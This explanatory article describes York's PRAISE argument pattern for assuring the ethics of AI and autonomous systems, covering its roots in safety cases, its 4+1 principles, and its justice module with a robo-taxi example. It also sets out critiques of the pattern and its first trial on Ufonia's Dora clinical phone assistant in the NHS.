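# PRAISE: York's argument pattern for assuring the ethics of AI and autonomous systems

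## What is PRAISE, and what is the safety case it extends?

PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance) is a template for arguing, with evidence, that using a particular AI or autonomous system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas developed it in the University of York's computer science department. It extends the safety case, a structured argument engineers use to show that an aircraft or a reactor is acceptably safe, from safety to ethics as a whole.

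*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) reports that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019. Governments then began turning principles into proposed regulation, much of it too abstract to guide developers. There are also practical tools, such as dataset audits, fairness metrics and model cards (short documents that report how a model performs under different conditions), but they mostly check one value at a time. Suppose a hiring system saves applicants weeks of waiting, wrongly rejects slightly more people from one group than from another, and gives nobody a way to contest a score. A fairness metric would measure only the difference in wrongful rejections. Someone still has to judge whether the system is acceptable overall, and PRAISE is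 meant to structure that judgement.

PRAISE's test of acceptability comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy. Using a system is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in its intended context. Affected stakeholders are the groups that gain from the system, bear its risks or have their autonomy limited by it.

Porter and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in March 2022. *AI and Ethics* accepted it in May 2023, published it online that year and assigned it to a 2024 issue. Part of the paper's funding came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million effort that Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York funded from 2018 to 2023. The programme worked mostly on safety, and the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists 26 demonstrator projects and 169 peer-reviewed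 papers. In April 2024 the university announced the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, with the same two partners. The centre's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* now offers the template alongside its safety methods and suggests that it could become a "gold standard" for ethics assurance.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The claim includes the setting because a drug pump that is safe in intensive care, with a nurse at the bedside, may not be safe in a patient's kitchen. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property of interest, including safety.

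The safety case came out of the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing pile at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Nuclear site licences still require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator.

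The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and the industry was formally required to produce them. As Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, the inquiry's report held that a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they have looked for the dangers systematically, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

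This history stems from a change in how British regulators work. Under a prescriptive regime, a manufacturer claims safety by meeting a list of technical requirements. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the goal and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system meets it, which Sujan and colleagues say gives operators both more flexibility and more responsibility. The goal-based approach suits technologies that don't yet have a good list of requirements, which probably explains why people who work on AI took an interest. Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They also stress that engineers begin a proper safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

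### Writing the argument down

Safety cases can be very long, and readers can easily lose track of the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at York in the 1990s, is a way to draw the argument as a diagram. A *goal* is a claim. A *strategy* explains how a set of smaller claims, the sub-goals, supports a larger one. *Context* defines the terms, such as what the system is and where people will use it. A *solution*, at the bottom of the diagram, is a reference to evidence for a claim that doesn't need to be broken down further.

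A toy argument for a hospital infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a steady rate, takes three lines:

- Goal: the pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on a general ward.
- Strategy: show that each known hazard is under control; for overdose, the sub-goal is that the pump never runs faster than the rate set on it.
- Solution: the report of the bench tests on the flow limiter.

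A context element would define "general ward". Larger arguments also use *modules*, self-contained parts that different teams can write separately. If another team had argued in its own module that the pump's alarms are reliable, the main argument could refer to that claim as an *away goal* without repeating the support for it.

Every line of the toy argument could be true and the pump could still kill someone. A nurse might key in ten times the intended dose, a hazard missing from the list, and the pump would deliver it at exactly the rate set. Porter and colleagues therefore follow Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who say an assurance case gives "defeasible reasons" for believing a claim, meaning good reasons that new information could defeat. Unlike a proof, an assurance case doesn't guarantee its conclusion even if its premises are true. It is useful partly because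 it lays out the steps so that other people can look for the missing hazard. An ethics argument can miss hazards too, and is probably more likely to, since lists of ethical hazards are newer and less settled than lists of mechanical ones.

PRAISE is an argument pattern, a reusable template for writing assurance cases for particular systems. It has blanks for the system, its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. A team that fills them in for one system and attaches the evidence has written an ethics assurance case. The pattern alone cannot show that a system is ethically acceptable, which would take a completed case with good evidence. The York authors fixed the structure in advance, but they want the people directly affected by a system to help fill it in and check it, and they accept that this may change the pattern. They illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service.

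### The 4+1 principles

PRAISE rests on four core principles and a supporting one:

- Justice: the balance of benefits, tolerable residual risks and constraints on human autonomy is equitable across affected stakeholders. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have managed the hazards.
- Beneficence: affected stakeholders benefit from the use of the system.
- Non-maleficence: the use of the system does them no unjustified harm.
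- Respect for human autonomy: people can still run their lives by their own reasons and motives.
- Transparency, the "+1": people can get the information they need about the system's workings and about the human decisions behind it.

Some of these principles cover more than their names suggest. Beneficence requires a developer to show that there is a reason to have the system at all, a question that Porter and colleagues think regulators have been slow to take up. Non-maleficence covers all of traditional safety engineering, which they consider already part of ethics, and adds psychological harm, invasions of privacy, lost jobs, and damage to society and the environment. It also covers discriminatory bias. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers usually class discrimination as an injustice, whether or not it harms anyone, but they include it here because it is more practical to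 deal with it alongside other hazards. They return to fairness under justice.

The four core principles come from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Before PRAISE, several writers had noticed that they closely match the values that recur in AI guidelines. Porter and colleagues also justify choosing them on the grounds that they have proved usable in medicine, so engineers and operators with no training in philosophy may be able to use them too.

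PRAISE changes the meaning of one of the four principles, autonomy. Medical ethics protects *personal* autonomy, chiefly against doctors who would override a patient's wishes for the patient's own good. PRAISE uses the term *human* autonomy and focuses on the threat from the growing power of software and the companies that make it. A recommender system may nudge people into doing things they otherwise would not. A credit-scoring system may judge applicants on arbitrary features that they could not reasonably endorse and cannot change. A human supervisor may find it physically impossible to stop a machine. A signed consent form would do little to fix these problems.

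Transparency has only a supporting role because, the authors argue, it matters only when it helps put the other principles into practice. It can also hinder them. A developer can hide a nefarious purpose among many disclosures, information about users can be used against them, and some security measures depend on secrecy. This seems a sound reason for giving transparency a lesser role, since more openness is not always ethically better and maximum openness would be the wrong goal. The "4+1" form echoes an earlier set of software safety principles, which York colleagues of Habli and McDermid helped to write and in which the "+1" was confidence.

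The omission of responsibility is harder to accept. Surveys of AI guidelines list responsibility among the most often endorsed values, and Porter and colleagues include moral accountability and legal liability for accidents among the new problems that autonomous systems raise. One of the two grants behind the paper went to a project called "Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems". They leave responsibility out because they consider it a complicated goal with its own methods, particularly in law, and they envisage a separate responsibility argument that could one day connect to this one. Until then, a team could complete every part of the pattern without settling who is responsible for an accident.

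### Are principles any use?

Luke Munn, of Western Sydney University, thinks the whole turn to principles has been a mistake. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. This criticism is relevant to PRAISE because the list Munn treats as typical contains the same four principles that PRAISE uses, plus "explicability".

Munn argues that the principles are meaningless because everyone can endorse a word like "beneficence" and then define it to suit an existing product. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because ethics has little place in engineers' degree courses or workplaces. Munn cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics and found no discernible difference from a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues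 interviewed people at five companies developing AI and found that none of them took ethics into account in their development work, though all thought it important. The principles are toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. When Google set up an outside council in 2019 to review its AI projects, the council had no power to veto any.

Munn would prefer more modest technical work, such as balancing datasets and documenting their origins, and broader efforts to reduce the social inequalities that AI systems reproduce.

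Porter and colleagues respond to the charge of meaninglessness by saying that they define their terms and give trade-offs between values an explicit place in the argument. This partly answers the charge, because a company that defines "benefit" to suit itself must at least do so in writing, next to the evidence, where a critic can find it. But the definitions depend on the words "equitable", "tolerable" and "unjustified", which are about as contestable as the terms they explain. People still have to make their own judgements, though the pattern shows them where.

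Their answer on isolation is weaker. They point out that the pattern has room for Munn's humbler work, since checking the provenance and quality of training data falls under non-maleficence. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks principles must crowd out such work. One could add that engineers in safety-critical industries already know the assurance case, so they would meet ethics in a familiar form. But neither point addresses the experiment, which tested whether reminding developers of ethics changes what they do. Munn's broader programme on power and inequality gets no direct reply.

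Porter and colleagues predict that regulators will draw on principles-based frameworks when they issue guidance and eventually when they approve systems, and that companies will then find ethics harder to ignore. Safety cases can be enforced because British law requires them from offshore operators and because regulators in such industries can withhold permission to operate. Porter and colleagues cite no comparable requirement for an ethics assurance case, and without one, a company that dislikes where its argument is heading can stop writing it.

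A different objection comes from within medical ethics, where the four principles have been controversial for decades. Casuists hold that each hard case is unique and that people should judge it by comparing it with clear, well-understood cases. Stephen Toulmin argued on these grounds that relying on principles overrides people's "proper feeling for the deeper demands of ethics". Toulmin also devised the model of informal argument that GSN, the notation PRAISE uses, builds on.

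The authors reply that reasoning from cases can work alongside the four principles, that applying a principle takes judgement anyway, and that their pattern is a starting point for deliberation and should never be used as a checklist. This answers the claim that principles and judgement exclude each other, but it does less to address how people behave when given a template. Cullen also wanted safety cases to make operators think, but Sujan and colleagues report criticism that they have sometimes encouraged box-ticking.

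Porter and colleagues say that the 4+1 principles are not sufficient for good outcomes, and not necessary either, since other approaches could also work. They claim only that the principles offer "a promising contribution" when built into a practicable framework. They therefore have to show that the principles help, but not that they work better than Munn's alternatives. They also put the case for the principles in a separate module of the pattern, which gives anyone who sides with Munn or Toulmin a specific claim to dispute.

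## How does the argument show that using a system is ethically acceptable?

The pattern's top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable, meaning that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. A team begins by filling in the details of this claim for its own system. Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers, with no human driver, from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team would describe the vehicles, the area's residents, its usual traffic and pedestrian flow, and its boundaries.

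The claim concerns use because use covers more than design. If a company develops its taxis unethically, for instance by exploiting the workers who label its training images, a careful operator and well-behaved passengers can't make the service acceptable. Another company might engineer its taxis flawlessly but sell them to an operator who misuses them, and a claim about design alone would not cover that misuse.

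Each principle has its own module. The justice module supports the top claim directly, and the modules on benefit, harm and autonomy support the justice module. A team would work upwards, first recording the benefits, residual risks and constraints on autonomy in three matrices and then judging whether they are distributed equitably.

### Benefits and harms

In both the benefit and harm modules, the team names the groups concerned and lists what each might gain or suffer. The team must then show that it has classified each benefit or harm correctly, established how likely it is, judged how much it matters to that group, and arranged to monitor it for as long as the system is in use.

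Cleaner air for pedestrians, for example, would count as an environmental benefit. The team would need evidence that low-carbon taxis would probably improve the air, and could ask pedestrians or their representatives how much they care about it. Someone would have to keep measuring the air once the service was running. In the harm module, the danger of a taxi hitting a pedestrian would count as a physical hazard and go through the same steps, with severity in place of impact. Porter and colleagues accept benefits that a team can realistically expect as well as ones already achieved, but they quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

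The paper lists six groups that might benefit from the taxis: passengers, other people in the area such as pedestrians and residents, workers who develop and deploy the taxis, the manufacturer, the operator, and the city council. It lists the same groups, plus local taxi drivers, as being at risk. Besides collisions, the possible harms include exploitation in the supply chain, the energy used to train the models, and legal or reputational trouble for the companies.

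A team may be able to justify exposing people to a risk because it is small and improbable, because the people exposed also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding, as in urgent medicine. On its own, the last reason might let a company excuse harm to a few people by pointing to gains for many others, but the justice module is stricter than that.

### Autonomy and transparency

The autonomy module covers a smaller set of people, those closest to the system. For the robo-taxis these are passengers, pedestrians, residents, other road users (including taxi drivers) and directly affected workers. The team has to support five claims about them:

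- No undue nudging: the taxis don't manipulate or coerce people into choices.
- No deception: the taxis don't mislead people or misinform them.
- Responsiveness to people's reasons: the taxis act on features of the world that the people affected would endorse. A passenger alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
- Informed consent: people have the information and the opportunity to agree to the system's use or opt out.
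- Physical control: people can stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions. They need enough time, knowledge and skill to do so, and controls they can reach. Where they can't override the taxi, it should stop safely by itself.

The stag party would presumably endorse being picked up, and Porter and colleagues leave such conflicts between groups to further work. Consent is even harder to establish, since a pedestrian can hardly opt out of sharing the street with robo-taxis. Where individual consent isn't feasible, Porter and colleagues would let trusted and trustworthy regulators give it on people's behalf. This is practical, but for most people on the street the consent claim would then amount to little more than official approval.

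The transparency module supports the others. A remote operator, for example, would need a warning from the taxi that bad weather may soon force an emergency stop. If the taxis often failed to hand over control in one part of town, investigators would need to know who had changed the training data, and why. Porter and colleagues judge information by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. People should receive the right amount of information (quantity), and it should be true (quality), relevant (relevance) and understandable to them (manner). How much is the right amount is still an open question.

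### Two groups in the matrices

Porter and colleagues don't fill in the matrices for the robo-taxi service or give any figures for it, such as an accident rate or the number of drivers who might lose work. Their scattered remarks on pedestrians and human taxi drivers fit into the three matrices as follows.

| | Pedestrians | Human taxi drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Greater physical safety; cleaner air | None listed |
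| Residual risks | Injury; anxiety or stress; bias, if the training data doesn't represent local people; invasion of privacy by cameras | Loss of work to the robo-taxis |
| Constraints on autonomy | Possible inability to stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi | Among the road users whose autonomy is at stake, but with no specific constraint listed |

The middle row lists risks that nobody has managed yet. A real residual risk matrix would list only the risks that remained after engineers had taken steps to reduce them, such as retraining the model on more representative data.

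Filling in the cells properly would be difficult. Porter and colleagues call measurement the main practical limitation of their model, and they don't describe how to carry out the analysis at each stage. Engineers have long experience of estimating physical risk, but Porter and colleagues know of no settled way to measure non-financial benefits, constraints on autonomy, or harms such as anxiety, lost privacy and economic exclusion. They also don't set thresholds for how much of each is tolerable. A team may also lack a baseline, such as how anxious pedestrians felt before the taxis arrived. Porter and colleagues suggest writing the uncertainty into the matrices so that people can take it into account when they judge the distribution, which leaves a great deal to be settled in the justice module.

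### The justice module

In PRAISE, an equitable distribution aims to treat people fairly in light of existing injustices and imbalances between groups, so it need not be an equal one. After arguing about benefit, harm and autonomy separately, the team looks across all three matrices at once, in three steps.

The team starts by removing what Porter and colleagues call problematic role combinations, an idea they adapt from Hansson. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned in a decision about risk into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person can hold several of these roles, and some combinations signal an ethical problem. PRAISE keeps the first two roles and replaces the decision-maker with the person whose autonomy is at risk. It rules out three situations:

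- A group bears risk and gets no benefit.
- A group bears risk, gets only a minimal benefit and receives no compensation.
- A group bears risk and has its autonomy unduly constrained.

The taxi drivers in the table are in the first situation. Even if a company argued that drivers benefit from the cleaner air too, the second rule would still require somebody to compensate them, because slightly cleaner air is a minimal benefit compared with losing their livelihood. If pedestrians' gain in safety turned out to be tiny, the same rule would require the decision-makers to increase it or offer them something else.

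To fix such a problem, the team can change the taxis, the streets they drive on or the way the operator uses them. If no change removes the problem, the authors' working assumption is that deploying the system would not be ethically acceptable. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, a large enough gain to passengers could outweigh the drivers' loss even if the drivers got nothing.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of work in the life sciences, quotes a principle of Hansson's that helps explain these rules. Everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary driving can pass this test, since people who endanger one another on the roads also benefit from being allowed to drive. Hansson's principle protects each individual,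 but the PRAISE matrices list groups, which can hide harm to some of their members. The taxis might benefit pedestrians as a group but make a blind pedestrian less safe, because she used to rely on drivers noticing her white cane.

A team could catch some such cases in the next step, where it checks that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. For example, passengers might get a more convenient service that people with disabilities can't use. The new service might also mean that low-income residents have to go further to find affordable transport. To spot these effects, the team needs to know the area's population and economy well. What it finds may again lead to changes in the taxis, the streets or the service.

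The last step is to seek reflective equilibrium on the distribution that remains. The political philosopher John Rawls used this method to work out principles of justice, and PRAISE applies it to the narrower question of whether this distribution of benefits, risks and constraints is acceptable. Using the three matrices, a team from several disciplines meets with the affected stakeholders or their trusted representatives. They move back and forth between their intuitions about what seems wrong, ethical principles (including ones outside the 4+1), and technical, financial and legal facts, proposing adjustments as they go. They stop when everyone can endorse the result without making an unpalatable compromise or asking for a further change.

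For the robo-taxis, Porter and colleagues imagine a deal with several conditions. The council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. It also alters the area to suit vulnerable pedestrians and passengers. The developer and operator guarantee privacy, and further consultation checks that the taxis aren't unduly nudging residents' daily behaviour. The taxi drivers had no benefits listed at first, and the argument can succeed only if someone agrees to provide some, so the drivers receive adequate compensation, perhaps retraining or other work.

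### Reasonable rejection

Porter and colleagues require that no affected stakeholder could *reasonably* object to the system's use. They don't require that nobody actually objects, since anyone can object to anything. This is a normative test of what people would be justified in rejecting, which a survey can't settle.

The argument relies on the idea that a decision is justified if free and rational people of equal moral status would agree to it. Philosophers disagree about how to imagine that agreement. John Rawls asks people to reason behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know their own place in society, so a company director who might turn out to be a taxi driver has a selfish reason to treat taxi drivers well. T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are but assumes that, besides their own advantage, they want a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject.

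The authors admit that both pictures are fictions, because nobody lives behind a veil and people don't always act from moral motives. They choose Scanlon's because a director in a meeting can't forget being a director, but the others can hold the director to a shared aim and ask for reasons that a taxi driver could accept. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), who tried the pattern on a healthcare telephone system in *Ethics in conversation*, say that this choice may change in later versions. It seems sensible for a working meeting, though it gives up some protection, since the veil makes even selfish people consider everyone's position, whereas Scanlon's approach needs them to be willing to justify themselves to each other.

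### Does the conclusion follow?

After completing the three steps, the team infers from the equitable distribution that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy. The whole pattern depends on this inference, which Porter and colleagues defend only briefly, by appealing to the hypothetical agreement just described.

The argument depends heavily on what "equitable" means. If a distribution is equitable only when nobody could reasonably reject it, the inference holds but doesn't help the team, which would have to establish the top claim before the claim meant to support it. Porter and colleagues seem to use the word in a sense more independent of the top claim, but then a person might accept that a distribution is equitable and still have good grounds to reject the decision. For example, residents could agree that the taxis share out gains and risks fairly but object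 that the council would have helped everyone more by running extra buses. Someone could raise this objection during the search for reflective equilibrium, but none of the steps that Porter and colleagues describe requires a comparison with alternatives.

It is also unclear who decides what is reasonable. Suppose a sixty-year-old taxi driver turns down retraining and asks for a pension, which the operator says it can't afford. Under the normative test, neither refusal settles the matter by itself. Someone has to judge whether each is reasonable, and in practice that will be the people in the meeting.

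Whether they agree would be useful evidence, but it could mislead. People may agree because they are tired, poorly informed or afraid of getting nothing, and a representative may accept terms that the drivers themselves would not. One stubborn participant may reject a fair arrangement. Porter and colleagues rule out deployment when there are role combinations that the team can't remove, but they don't say what to do if the meeting ends in disagreement.

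The authors worry that participants with "the deepest pockets" may keep rejecting any distribution that doesn't put their own interests first. Other affected stakeholders could then reasonably reject a decision those participants had dominated. To prevent the module from becoming a forum for dominant interests, the authors recommend a multidisciplinary team, adequate representation of the most vulnerable groups at risk, and an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion aimed at a conclusion the team could justify to everyone.

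These safeguards help, but they don't specify who appoints or pays the ethicist, or what happens if the ethicist objects and the company goes ahead. Dropping the decision-maker from Hansson's three roles may be a weakness here, because the matrices can show that the operator gains and the drivers bear the risk, but have no place to record that the operator also makes the decision. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* includes an explicit analysis of power, which a team using PRAISE could reasonably borrow.

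Even participants with equal power and good will would struggle to compare benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that these are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale, such as money or years of healthy life, can rank them all. Better measurements could show how much cleaner the air was and how many drivers had lost work, but not how much clean air makes up for a lost job. Kaas and colleagues would probably answer that this is where they want people to use judgement, and that every other method faces the same problem. Still, two careful groups could reach different verdicts from identical matrices.

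Deciding which stakeholders to count as affected is also difficult. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the miners who dig up the minerals, the workers in semiconductor factories and the people who label training images, and also whether to include people ten years from now or future generations. They don't settle the question. Including fewer people keeps the work manageable, but they warn that it can become "wilful myopia", in which the team judges a system acceptable because they left out the people it seriously harms.

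Including more people in the argument would make it much harder to complete. Miners could send a representative to the meeting to ask for better conditions, but someone would have to speak for people not yet born without being able to consult them. If the taxis left future generations with environmental damage and no benefit, they would be a group that bears only risk, and the pattern's rule would count against deployment however well the service treated everyone alive today.

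## What happened when the pattern was tried on a real system?

The pattern was first applied to a real system with Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients for routine clinical conversations. The British company Ufonia makes it. By July 2023, when Kaas and colleagues reported their case study, 12 NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England, had commissioned it. Its best-tested job was the check-up after cataract surgery. Hospital staff book a patient into a Dora clinic much as they would book an appointment with a clinician. Dora calls the patient and asks about symptoms, Ufonia checks the quality of the calls, and the hospital receives the results. For some kinds of call, a clinician then reviews the results and arranges to speak to anyone who may have a problem.

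Dora had already met the usual regulatory requirements. It was a registered medical device, and most hospitals used it under two NHS England standards for clinical safety. The team wanted to know whether PRAISE was workable and whether it would add anything.

They held four workshops, each a semi-structured discussion of different parts of the pattern. After covering benefits, harms and autonomy, they used a transparency workshop to identify the assumptions behind their earlier claims (for example, that a consistent service makes patients healthier) and to look for evidence. The last workshop dealt with justice. Of the paper's six authors, three worked for Ufonia and the other three had helped design PRAISE, so all had a stake in the product or the method. They planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later, and they call their results interim.

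### The evidence about Dora

The team had figures for the system as it was by 2023. In a study of accuracy, researchers compared Dora's recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who didn't know what Dora had recommended. Dora flagged 94% of the patients who the ophthalmologist thought needed further attention (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 85% to 98%, so the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%.

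In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls in ordinary use, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them (60%, or 44% of all calls) then needed no appointment with a clinician. In an acceptability study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. An economic analysis compared 92 follow-ups by Dora with 97 standard ones and estimated a saving of about £2,550, or less than £30 a patient.

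Ufonia staff co-wrote all of these studies except the economic analysis. That is common with a new medical product, but it makes outside assessments more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a November 2026 review, counts the accuracy study among the strongest clinical evidence on AI follow-up after cataract surgery. It concludes that the results justify further prospective evaluation but don't show that Dora could replace conventional visits for everyone.

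A Dutch trial gives one reason for caution. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (2025) reports that face-to-face examinations four weeks after surgery revealed problems in four patients who had no symptoms. Both Dora and the clinician who reviewed the calls had missed these problems. A human caller would probably have missed them too, so the cause may be the use of phone calls rather than Dora. An ethics case has to separate these possibilities, and Kaas and colleagues list the safety of calls made by humans as something they still needed to find out.

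### Gains and risks for each group

The workshops identified possible benefits and risks for four groups, of which these are the main ones:

| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent follow-up; convenience; no travel costs | Missed complications; bias; loss of private data; difficulty expressing themselves fully |
| Frontline clinicians | Less repetitive work; more time for skilled work | Lost training; a workload of only hard cases; unclear legal liability |
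| Healthcare providers | Lower costs; better use of staff; meeting performance targets | Too many referrals; trouble connecting IT systems; legal and reputational damage |
| Ufonia | Profit; reputation | Legal and financial trouble; bad publicity; security failures |

The benefits to patients and providers had fairly good support. Earlier safety work had also dealt with many of the risks to patients. For instance, Ufonia had carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each.

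Dora frees some of clinicians' time, but they gain from this only if their hospital lets them spend it on training or more demanding work. Trainees may lose useful practice, since they learn partly by making routine calls. Experienced staff may burn out sooner if Dora handles the easy patients and leaves them the difficult ones. Kaas and colleagues cite research in which health information technology made burnout worse in some workplaces and better in others, so they couldn't assume that less routine work would benefit either group.

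Clinicians also have little say, because the provider decides to use Dora and individual clinicians generally have no opportunity to consent. They can intervene at the start, but are less able to once Ufonia has the patient list. Dora's main advantage is that it can ring all 80 patients on a clinic list at once, and this is hard to separate from the loss of control because no clinician could step into 80 conversations.

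If a patient then comes to harm, the clinician may get the blame. Kaas and colleagues borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe this. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, a person in a moral crumple zone takes responsibility for harm involving an automated system they barely controlled. Kaas and colleagues found it unclear how far the reviewing clinician would be liable if Dora cleared a patient who had an infection and the clinician agreed, or if Dora raised a correct warning and the clinician overruled it. Responsibility became one of the main worries of PRAISE's first trial, although the pattern has no module for it. The team could record the burden on clinicians as a possible injustice, but they couldn't use the pattern to work out who should carry it instead.

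Patients had somewhat more control because they could hang up, and the team treated staying on the line as implicit consent. The team judged that Dora doesn't deceive patients and bases its recommendations on clinically relevant facts. It does nudge patients to some degree, because they may change how they speak to suit a machine, and this seems to vary between groups of patients.

Dora worked poorly for people whose first language isn't English, people with more complicated needs and people who dislike the telephone. The team thought that these patients might get worse care than others, or feel that they did. Patients who can't use Dora might still benefit from the clinic time it frees. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four weeks after the service introduced Dora.

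In the justice workshop, the team proposed several adjustments:

- Let patients choose a human call, and give them a number to ring if they are worried.
- Have providers or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure.
- Have providers make clear who is responsible for what, support their clinicians and give them opportunities to develop their skills.
- Tell patients and clinicians more clearly how Dora affects them, and design workable ways to opt out.
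- Press for legislation on clinicians' responsibilities when they work with AI.

### Why the top claim stayed open

Kaas and colleagues left open whether any affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the use of Dora. Under the pattern's rules, deployment is unacceptable if a group bears risk and has its autonomy unduly constrained. They found no clear case of this, but only by assuming that the constraints on patients and clinicians were not "undue".

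They had some grounds for the assumption. NHS patients can often opt out of a treatment or service without having had the chance to opt in, and clinicians already follow protocols that departments, regions or national bodies choose for them. Dora's constraints look fairly normal by comparison. But normal constraints can still be unjustified, and a clinician following an ordinary protocol can at least talk to the patient. Kaas and colleagues accept that the question is open and leave it to the wider workshops.

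Kaas and colleagues also say that parts of the wider health system may have to change before Dora is beyond reasonable objection, and neither a hospital nor Ufonia could make any legal changes needed. On a strict reading, the 2023 argument did not yet show that Dora was ethically acceptable, though hospitals were already using it. Kaas and colleagues intend teams to make the argument before deployment and review it afterwards. They started after deployment, which is reasonable for a first trial of a method, but it meant that no decision to deploy Dora depended on the result.

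The discussion also lacked most of the people whose agreement the pattern requires. Of the four groups in the table, only Ufonia had employees among the authors. The authors' agreement on a list of adjustments is little evidence of whether a junior doctor or a patient with poor English would have accepted it.

Even with everyone present, the group would have had no common scale for comparing benefits, risks and limits on autonomy. Kaas and colleagues think it is hard to compare even two benefits, such as better eye health for a patient and better professional skills for a doctor.

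In practice, the team got around the problem by looking for changes that would shrink the losses, which left less to weigh. This is sensible but limited, because every patient who chooses a human call uses some of the clinic time that Dora was supposed to free, and somebody has to decide how much of that time to give back. Kaas and colleagues leave the method of comparison to future work, with input from all the affected groups.

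### Dora since 2023

Dora had conducted more than 60,000 NHS appointments by July 2025, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the English version that NHS hospitals now use. This rule-based version asks about a set list of symptoms, such as pain, redness and flashing lights, and a fixed algorithm turns the answers into a pass or fail for a clinician to review. In a newer version, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, conducts a more open conversation, but the fixed algorithm still produces the pass or fail.

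Patients seem to treat newer versions of Dora differently. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) examined calls from clinical trials and user testing in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*. When an earlier version asked patients how they were feeling, they tended to give a minimal answer such as "good". More patients thanked the later versions for asking, and some asked how Dora was in return. Ufonia had changed the voice, the response time, the language model and its instructions together, so Hazel and colleagues can't say which change mattered.

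A patient who thanks a machine hasn't necessarily mistaken it for a person. But the 2023 workshops treated the absence of deception as settled, and a team updating the case would need new evidence for it. The team would also need to check how freer conversation affects the risk of misinformation.

There has been progress for one of the poorly served groups, patients who need a language other than English. Ufonia and Moorfields are preparing to trial Dora in ten such languages with 800 cataract patients, who will all still attend their usual appointment in person. To prepare the Turkish version, Sevgi and colleagues consulted seven Turkish speakers in May 2025. Some of them relied on their adult children to interpret and wanted to discuss their health in private. They would accept calls from Dora on conditions that included advance notice from the hospital, proof that the call was genuine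 and a clinician for complex problems.

The 2023 workshops lacked this sort of evidence, but it comes from a handful of people recruited by one charity, who were advising on design rather than judging whether hospitals should deploy Dora at all. Ernest Lim and Aisling Higham of Ufonia, who co-wrote the PRAISE study, also worked on the consultation. But Sevgi and colleagues present the consultation as a response to language barriers and don't trace it to the ethics case. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy is a partner in the trial, and its announced role is to support a safety framework.

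### The tests of effectiveness

Porter and colleagues had said in advance that they would take it as a sign that PRAISE works if teams could carry it out, if it raised ethically important issues that other methods would miss, and if it led to concrete changes that made a system's effects more equitable. A longer-term sign would be that people welcomed systems with an ethics case more warmly, and adopted them more widely, than systems without one.

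The Dora study partly meets the first of these tests. A small team worked through every module in four workshops and found the process challenging but "surprisingly practical". However, they reported their findings in prose and a summary table, and did not produce a finished argument with a supported top claim. They also left out environmental damage to keep the work manageable. It is not yet known whether the process is still practical when patients, managers and regulators take part.

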